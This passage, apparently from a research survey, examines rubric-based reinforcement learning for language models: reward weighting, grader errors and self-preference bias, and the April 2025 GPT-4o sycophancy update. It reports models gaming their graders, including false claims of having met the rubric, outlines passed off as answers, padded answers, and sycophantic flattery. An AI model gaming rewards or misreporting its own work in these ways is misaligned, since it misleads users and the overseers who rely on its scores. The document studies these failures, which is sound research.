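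Conflict between rules can make the covariance negative. Suppose that 90% of overlong answers make each of the five mentions, compared with 48% of concise ones. A concise answer earns one point for conciseness but makes 2.1 fewer mentions on average, so it scores 1.1 points lower overall. Training then makes concise answers rarer, even though the rubric still rewards conciseness. If those percentages hold as long answers become more common, the variance of the conciseness rule grows, and so does the pressure against it. The model could avoid the conflict by learning to make all five mentions briefly, but that is harder than writing more.

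Experiments with two competing rewards suggest that models often learn the easier one first. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. They then lowered the weight on the length reward for a larger model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Under GRPO, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition mathematics test by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Only lowering it to 0.25 clearly increased that share.

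Dividing by the standard deviation explains part of this. Suppose none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and only one is short. The short answer's lead comes entirely from the length reward, and the division cancels that reward's weight, so the answer ends up about 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) identify this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* as a reason no single weight is safe across easy and hard prompts.

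A proof for a simplified model with two pass-or-fail rewards shows that GRPO converges on the easier reward whenever the two count equally and the harder one is less reliable to obtain, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one. The accompanying experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to give correct answers in fewer than 200 tokens, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

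| Reward | Problems solved | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21% | 9 |
| Brevity counted only if the answer is correct | 58% | 175 |

With either set of weights, the model stopped working through problems and just guessed. In another test, Li and colleagues rewarded negative final answers, which are rarely correct. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected correctness in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in a 1.7-billion-parameter one, so weights that are safe for one model may fail for another.

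These are extreme cases, because a nine-token guess earns the whole brevity reward. Neither study used a rubric with fifteen rules, which offers fewer such shortcuts. The easy reward in these studies was also for brevity, whereas in the medical rubric it is for mentions, which are easier to produce than good judgement. Still, the results show that a developer cannot rely on a small weight to limit an easy rule's influence.

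### Training on one category at a time

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan (2026) objects to adding the scores together at all, because points for an easy quality such as completeness can hide failures on a harder one such as accuracy. The proposed method, ARL-RR, sorts the criteria into five categories (accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality) and trains the model on one category at a time.

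The paper supports this with a theorem about variance. If all the categories have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two is below ρ, then the variance of the combined reward satisfies

Var(R) < σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ β_m²)

where β_m is category m's share of the total weight. For five equal categories with ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.6σ². When Lan scored 16 answers to each prompt in HealthBench, the combined reward had an average variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate categories.

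Lan argues that the lower variance makes it harder to tell strong answers from mediocre ones. But the paper's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo a uniform shrinkage of the scores. A more plausible problem is that strengths and weaknesses cancel out. An accurate but incomplete answer can receive the same total as a complete but inaccurate one, and the algorithm then can't learn from the difference between them.

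All four Qwen models tested scored higher with alternating training than with training on the combined reward, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model graded responses in training and in this evaluation. The comparison used overall scores, which can rise even when the score for one category falls.

Separating the categories prevents a completeness patch from diluting conciseness in the communication stage. But conciseness has no weight in stages for the other four categories, so the model could become less concise before the next communication stage. Searching for a better stage order raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 0.746, from an average of 0.712 for five random orders. Each category still appeared three times in the 15 stages, so the improvement came from the order alone.

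### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new reward that weakened an existing one. The new reward was based on user feedback, not a rubric rule, so the case is evidence about adding rewards in general.

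OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one update. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

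OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In terms of the influence formula, the new reward both diluted the old one and conflicted with it.

OpenAI's account does not separate those two effects. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish the reward weights or a comparison that removed one change at a time. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. The case involves a single update, so it gives no evidence that such effects build up over rounds of patching. It still meets the definition of value drift, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

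Several checks failed to detect the sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. That comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training now rewarded, so it was a poor test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Each change may therefore have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing.

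Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the positive results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

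OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The improvements it listed all concern testing, launch decisions and communication, not how it weights reward signals against each other.

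## When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good while GPT-4o was becoming more sycophantic. Within a single training run, a rubric score can also look good while answers get worse, even if nobody changes the rules. The misleading score then affects the patches developers write next.

A score can rise without better answers because the grader passes criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric, though applied correctly, leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two problems separately.

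### Credit that other judges reject

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection. They trained twice on each subject, changing only the grader. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of three reference judges on 92% of verdicts. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were passing criteria it should have failed. In science, these were more than four times as common as the reverse error.

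The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. Using three model families limits the effect of any one judge's biases, such as a tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models (self-preference bias).

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training grader now passed but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

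exploitation rate = (Σ w of newly passed criteria that all three judges reject) / (Σ w of all newly passed criteria)

Suppose the grader newly passes four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the judges unanimously reject the first and the last. The exploitation rate is (5 + 1) / 10 = 60%. If even one judge accepts a criterion, it does not count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

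Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate can rise because false gains multiply or because genuine ones run out, so the scores themselves also matter. In the weak-grader medical run, the training score kept rising, but the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, the same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316. Much of the training with the weak grader was therefore wasted, although the model still ended above its starting point on both measures.

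Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern under the weak grader in medicine. They earned higher reference scores than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All three models are small by current standards, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

The strong-grader figures are harder to interpret because the strong grader agreed with medical experts about as closely as the reference judges did. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, it scored 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, and the individual judges scored 79.7 to 80.9. Some of the credit that the judges rejected may therefore have been deserved. The weak grader scored 76.3, so the evidence that it gave undeserved credit is clearer.

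Other work uses similar comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes but a stronger judge rejects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to the reward to find the training step at which the model starts exploiting them.

### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort all 53,447 cases of rejected credit from the four main runs. The examples in the table are invented to illustrate each kind.

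| Error | Share | Example of a criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names a common and a dangerous cause of chest pain | Only the common cause |
| Treats something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | States that the drug causes drowsiness | Advice not to drive |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Recommends repeating the test after six weeks | General remarks about follow-up tests |

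The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better grader therefore makes fewer of these errors but still makes every kind.

The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was passing a criterion when one of its required parts was missing. A developer could make grading easier by splitting such a criterion into its parts, as long as the original weight is divided among them.

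### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive. The self-internalization gap needs no outside judge, because it compares the policy with itself when it can see the rubric. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and generate ten answers to each test prompt.
2. Calculate how likely the policy was to write each answer with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token. Values closer to zero mean a more likely answer.
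3. Calculate the same figure for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

In symbols, Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with). If the answers average −0.60 per token with the rubric and −0.90 without it, the gap is −0.30. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.75 and the other stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.15. The policy has then become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write when shown it.

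Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' score. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, near the point where the reference score peaked, while the training score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Across the three model sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a reference score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score gave a reference score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

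The reference judges scored answers written with the rubric at 0.75 to 0.83 throughout the weak medical run, so the gap is not distorted by a decline in those answers. The untrained model already scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, while the policy never scored above 0.38 without it. Much of what the policy had to learn was therefore which points a rubric was likely to reward.

For the same reason, the gap cannot show whether the rubric itself is faulty. In models trained with the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but those models still did badly when judges compared whole answers without a rubric.

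### A strong grader and a worse answer

For this second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the reference judges answers from the untrained model and from the medical model trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

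| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong grader as with the weak one. But even in science, where the result was closest, the model trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

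The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to avoid errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts and warnings an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

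During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, even though the judges' safety rating fell slightly. The trained model behaved as if completeness mattered more than accuracy and brevity, although nobody had decided that it should.

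This evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria were also longer and contained more incorrect claims. The proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of those criteria met, so the extra errors may come mainly from making more claims.

Even the rubric-free judges had instructions in their prompt to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Many developers would agree with these instructions, but they make the judges more likely to prefer the shorter answer.

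### When easy points outweigh a missing decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a clinical study from September 2026, found the same reversal and traced it to how the reward adds up criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical rubrics. They measured coverage with HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which produce the score developers usually publish. They measured appropriateness with separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

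Averaged over three training runs, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, more than half of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps. Given the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is to avoid burying the emergency referral in a long answer.

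Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases to check whether easy points could outweigh the most important decision. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical consultation. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

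R = (Σ W_g S_g) / (Σ W_g)

W_g is the total weight of group g, and S_g is 1 if the answer meets all the group's criteria and 0 if not. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that removes the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph before training, and the grader gives the answer one verdict per paragraph.

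Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has six rules of equal weight, three on urgent care and three on comfort at home. Under a weighted sum, an answer that never says to seek care but meets the other five rules scores 0.83, while one that covers urgent care fully but omits the home advice scores 0.50. With the rules in two groups, both answers score 0.50. Grouping removes the worse answer's lead but doesn't put the better answer ahead, because points still add up across groups.

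The researchers compared ProRubric with several other changes, using the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled and minor ones cut | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
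| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and new weights barely helped, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues also found effective, did as well as ProRubric. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose less than two points over the untrained model, so the penalty had mostly stopped the model from learning.

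None of the new scoring methods restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. One reason is that ProRubric's groups inherit the old weights. In the study's example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the emergency recognition group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer could fail it and still earn 75% of the reward.

The size of the fall depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores, measured a fall of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the training grader measured 8.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65), but did worse on criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

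The effect also varied by subject. On a separate set of general criteria, training with the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points in writing but lowered it by 7.1 in dialogue, 11.2 in science and 28.9 in medicine, where one missing decision can matter more than everything else in the answer. The average over seven benchmarks still rose, from 39.2 to 45.6.

### Whether another rule helps

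A developer who saw these long answers would probably add a rule against padding. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several such fixes in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same Qwen2.5 model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric.

| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
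|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Original rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general rules added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based rules | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New rules at every step (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general rules required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They targeted the observed faults but had little effect, perhaps because the RubricHub medical rubrics already average about 26 criteria per prompt.

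FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, changes the formula instead. A grader checks each sentence and counts the share that is both correct and useful for meeting the rubric. This share is the answer's precision, P. The reward combines it with rubric coverage, C:

R = 2PC / (P + C)

An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.2 scores only 0.33, so adding material helps only if enough of it is useful and true. Coverage was about three points lower with FORK than with the original rubric, but the answers were much shorter and GPT-5.4 usually preferred them.

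The win rates call for caution because GPT-5.4 judged the answers with a prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues that favours the qualities FORK rewards. One variant of FORK had a win rate of 20.7% with that prompt and 88.6% with another. Ryu and colleagues did not report the second prompt's results for the model trained on the original rubric. The growth in length does not depend on the judge, but the strength of the preference against the longer answers clearly does.

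A single added rule can have more effect if it carries enough weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a rule that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, with the same weight as an average ProRubric group (between a sixth and a third of the total). Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as from grouping, and coverage did not fall. Some improvement was to be expected because the rule closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, but most of the loss remained.

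### Claiming to have met the rubric

In one science run from *OPD Before RL*, the model's answers included false claims to have satisfied the rubric. By step 600, keyword matching flagged 75.2% of answers. For a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model wrote that its answer contained the full derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The answer received full marks. When the same grader rescored the flagged answers and required evidence, the run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

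The habit may have begun before reinforcement learning, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. Some of those answers may have claimed compliance, which the grader then rewarded. In a second run, the model instead learned to match the larger model's word probabilities while writing its own answers. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and rescoring barely changed its average.

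A model fine-tuned without the instruction to maximise the score still learned to write outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and received 30 points out of 30. By the end of the run, 42.6% of answers looked like outlines, and rescoring cut the average from 0.677 to 0.362. The search for outlines could also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, but the fall in the score shows that many of these answers lacked the required content.

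In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found a similar habit in a model that learned from a different grader. Of its 541 answers on IFEval, 56 explicitly claimed to follow the instructions, compared with 1 from the untrained model. By the strict measure, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after an adjustment for style.

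That grader could only read the answers, so it had no reliable way to check a word count. Liu and Wang's own grader can run a short program to count the words, and a claim in the answer cannot change the result. Models trained with that grader made at most two such claims. A model trained with a third grader, which also could only read the answers, made only one, so the lack of a checking tool allows this exploit but does not always lead to it.

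## Biases of model graders and model-written rules

A model grader may favour its own answers and those of related models, even when the criterion is as easy to check as a word count. Liu and Wang's program avoids this self-preference bias because it returns the same word count whichever model wrote the answer. The bias matters for rubric training because developers often grade a policy with the policy itself or a closely related model, and sometimes have the same family of models write the rules.

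### Measuring self-preference

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) write answers and grade each other's. Two of the three test sets, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, have criteria that a program can check. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with 5,685 separate tests, and the graders judged whether each solution would pass.

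The overestimation rate is the share of genuinely failed criteria that the grader passes anyway. A high rate may only mean that the grader is lenient with everyone, so the researchers divided its rate on its own answers by its average rate on models from other families:

overestimation ratio = (rate on its own answers) / (average rate on unrelated models' answers)

For example, Qwen3 235B broke 65 instructions on IFEval and passed 52 of them (80%) when it graded its own responses. It passed an average of 61.7% of the instructions that unrelated models broke. Its ratio is 0.80 / 0.617 = 1.30, so it was 30% more likely to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio below 1 means the grader is harsher on itself.

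The table gives the ratios for the largest model in each family and for GPT-oss-120B. HealthBench has no program to check its criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference.

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
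| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Self-preference is common but far from universal. On HealthBench, six of the 12 graders favoured their own outputs, four graded their own outputs more harshly, and two showed no clear difference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5 broke just 32 instructions there, so its ratio of 1.47 could easily be due to chance.

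GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench is not due to chance. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it passed 38% of its own failed solutions (128 of 337), compared with only 1.9% of those from unrelated models. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a strong bias towards the one model a developer may be training.

Some of the gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder for any grader to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B, so difficulty does not explain all of the bias.

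The bias also extends to related models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to overlook a failure by GPT-oss-120B as one by an unrelated model. On IFEval, extra reasoning raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but it also raised the model's bias ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

On IFEval, graders showed much stronger self-preference when asked which of two answers was better than when they used rubrics. Rubrics were no better in this respect than asking for a single overall score.

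### How leniency changes the reward

Suppose a grader always passes a criterion that an answer meets, and also passes a share f of the answers that fail it. The gap between its average verdicts on the two kinds of answer, which Fan and colleagues call the reward gain, is then 1 − f, so a rule with weight w has:

effective weight = w × (1 − f)

In the IFEval example, 1 − f is 0.20 for Qwen3 235B's own answers and 0.38 for unrelated models' answers. If those rates held during training, a policy from the same model would get about half as much reward for following an instruction as an unrelated policy.

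A grader's leniency changes the policy's priorities when it varies between rules. If two rules each have a weight of 3, but the grader overlooks 10% of failures on one and 60% on the other, their effective weights are 2.7 and 1.2. This unintentionally makes the first rule more than twice as important as the second.

A uniform bonus for the grader's own family has no such effect under GRPO, because every answer in a group receives it. Self-preference can still affect training if some of the policy's answers resemble the grader's own work more than others do. Pombal and colleagues found signs of this on LiveCodeBench when they asked nine graders whether they had written each answer. The ratio was 1.88 for answers the graders recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

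Training could therefore favour a style that the grader recognises. Suppose two answers break the same rule, which has a fifth of the total weight, and the grader misses the failure 80% of the time in the familiar style and 60% of the time in the other. The answer in the familiar style scores 0.04 more on average, although neither answer is better. Pombal and colleagues did not train any models, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

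### Medical scores and negative rules

Pombal and colleagues also measured how much self-preference changed a model's total score on HealthBench. They compared each grader's scores with the reference and subtracted the grader's average deviation across all 12 models to remove its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick's score for itself almost exactly matched the reference, and Gemma 3 12B marked itself down by 2.1 points.

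The true bias may be larger for some graders because the five reference models included one from every family. When the researchers removed the GPT model from the reference, GPT-5's overestimation ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

A skew of several points could mislead a developer who uses the same grader to choose between models from different families. It matters less when the developer compares two versions of one policy, if both receive the same bonus.

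Self-preference was slightly stronger on negative rules. Patches are often negative rules, as in DR Tulu and AMARIS, and Gunjal and colleagues prompted for "pitfall" rules about common mistakes when generating rubrics. If a grader is more likely to overlook a fault in answers from related models, a rule meant to correct one of those models will penalize it less.

A negative rule multiplied the odds of extra leniency towards the grader's own answer by only 1.08 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.16), which would raise a 20% chance of overlooking a fault to about 21%. The subject of the rule mattered more. The odds were multiplied by 2.2 for conversations about emergency referrals and by 6.5 for those about communication, though the second estimate is very uncertain (interval 1.1 to 38).

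In their prompt, Gunjal and colleagues tell the rule writer to give essential facts a weight of 5 and pitfalls only −1 or −2, and these weights are likely to matter more than this small bias. One essential fact outweighs two of the most heavily penalised mistakes, even if the grader catches both.

### What a panel of graders can fix

Pombal and colleagues also combined the largest model from each of the five families into a panel that decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the panel reduced the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, none of the changes was distinguishable from chance.

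A panel of graders can outvote one member's bias but not an error that most members share. On the IFEval instructions that all 12 models had broken, the five graders agreed more than chance would predict. Every response should have failed those instructions, so the graders must often have wrongly passed the same ones.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a clearer case of shared error. It compares several graders with human raters on essays by English learners, scored for six traits including grammar and vocabulary. At least 96.9% of each grader's errors were scores below the human label, so averaging the graders would still give scores that are too low. Raising all of a grader's scores by a constant removed most of the problem, and a constant error wouldn't affect GRPO anyway. But neither a constant shift nor GRPO would remove a shared error that varies between answers.

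Better rules do not make up for a grader that can't recognise quality. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak graders could not tell expert human writing from a model's writing in any of three fields, even with rubrics optimised to separate the two.

### When the rules leave priorities open

A grader's preferences can also affect the result even when it judges every criterion correctly. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person asking how to get to campus. The rubric has four criteria and no weights: the answer should name two travel options, mention the cost, select one option, and use at most 12 words. Answer A meets the first two and Answer B meets the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

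The rubric doesn't favour either set of weights, so a grader that picks a winner has added its own priority. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the grader doesn't state that priority. The term describes the verdict, not how the model reached it.

In one test, six open-weight models received the correct result on each of five criteria for 4,200 pairs of answers. The instructions allowed them to pick a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and banned weights, priorities and majority voting. All six models were right every time when one answer met this standard or the two were equal. But on the 1,345 pairs where each answer was better on at least one criterion, they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

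The researchers then swapped the order of the answers to exclude choices that depended on position. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, it chose the one that had won more criteria. These graders had used the banned majority vote. With such a grader, every patch adds another vote and so dilutes the older rules.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements of conflicting criteria. An explicit rule also worked for GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model that judged the answers' actual text. It named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the instructions did not specify how to handle the trade-off, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not state the priority behind its choice.

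These experiments concern overall comparisons. A grader doesn't have to weigh rules against each other when it gives a separate verdict on each one and a formula with fixed weights combines the verdicts into a reward. The problem can arise when the grader gives one rating for the whole rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' most successful method, or one verdict for a paragraph that combines several rules.

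Even when a grader follows a fixed formula, its values can affect individual verdicts. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses for which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness did not all favour the same response. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol should have named no winner, but it did so in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It applied the rule correctly every time to its own scores on the three qualities, but those scores differed from the raters' and removed the conflict.

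People also disagree about such scores. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to human ratings and checked the result against each rater's overall preference. The result disagreed with that preference in 0.6% of cases when they used the rater's own scores on the three qualities, and in 28.8% when they used the average of the other three raters' scores. A panel's average may therefore be a poor guide to any particular developer's priorities.

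### Kimi K2's self-grading

Moonshot AI deliberately leaves some priorities to its model Kimi K2 when K2 ranks its own answers. K2 applies the rules against reward hacking, human annotators' rules for particular kinds of request, and general rules on qualities such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Moonshot can make a rule mandatory, but K2 can weigh the other rules against its own prior judgement.

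Moonshot cautions that these rules may favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, so the model may overstate its certainty. It attributes this to the rules against reward hacking, which discourage disclaimers and hedging, such as saying the answer might be wrong, and to the clarity rule, which calls for a single, definite answer when the user wants a choice. Moonshot does not report how often this happens.

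The two published rules against reward hacking ban nearly the same flattery and self-praise as Huang and colleagues' veto, and neither mentions hedging. K2 may apply them more broadly than their wording requires, or Moonshot may have used additional, unpublished instructions. In either case, these rules may have made the model less likely to express doubt.

Moonshot updates the critic during training using tasks with checkable answers, to ground the critic's more subjective judgements. This could correct a critic that prefers wrong answers. It is less clear that this would teach the critic to prefer answers that express doubt, because a checkable task usually has one right answer.

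### Model-written and human-written rules

Model-written rules can have a similar bias towards definite answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how much 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but doesn't mention an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so an answer that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

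*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences. Human annotators wrote a short rubric for each prompt, usually four to six yes-or-no criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a grader chose the answer that people preferred, changing only the source of the rubric. The table gives the results for four of the seven graders.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
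|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven graders were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The gap was just as large for strong models as for weak ones. It was larger on safety prompts, where most methods using model-written rubrics chose the preferred answer less than 40% of the time, compared with around 90% with human rubrics.

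The researchers selected difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. That explains why some graders did worse than chance, and the gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. But training against a rubric also tends to produce long, polished answers, so these cases matter most for a reward.

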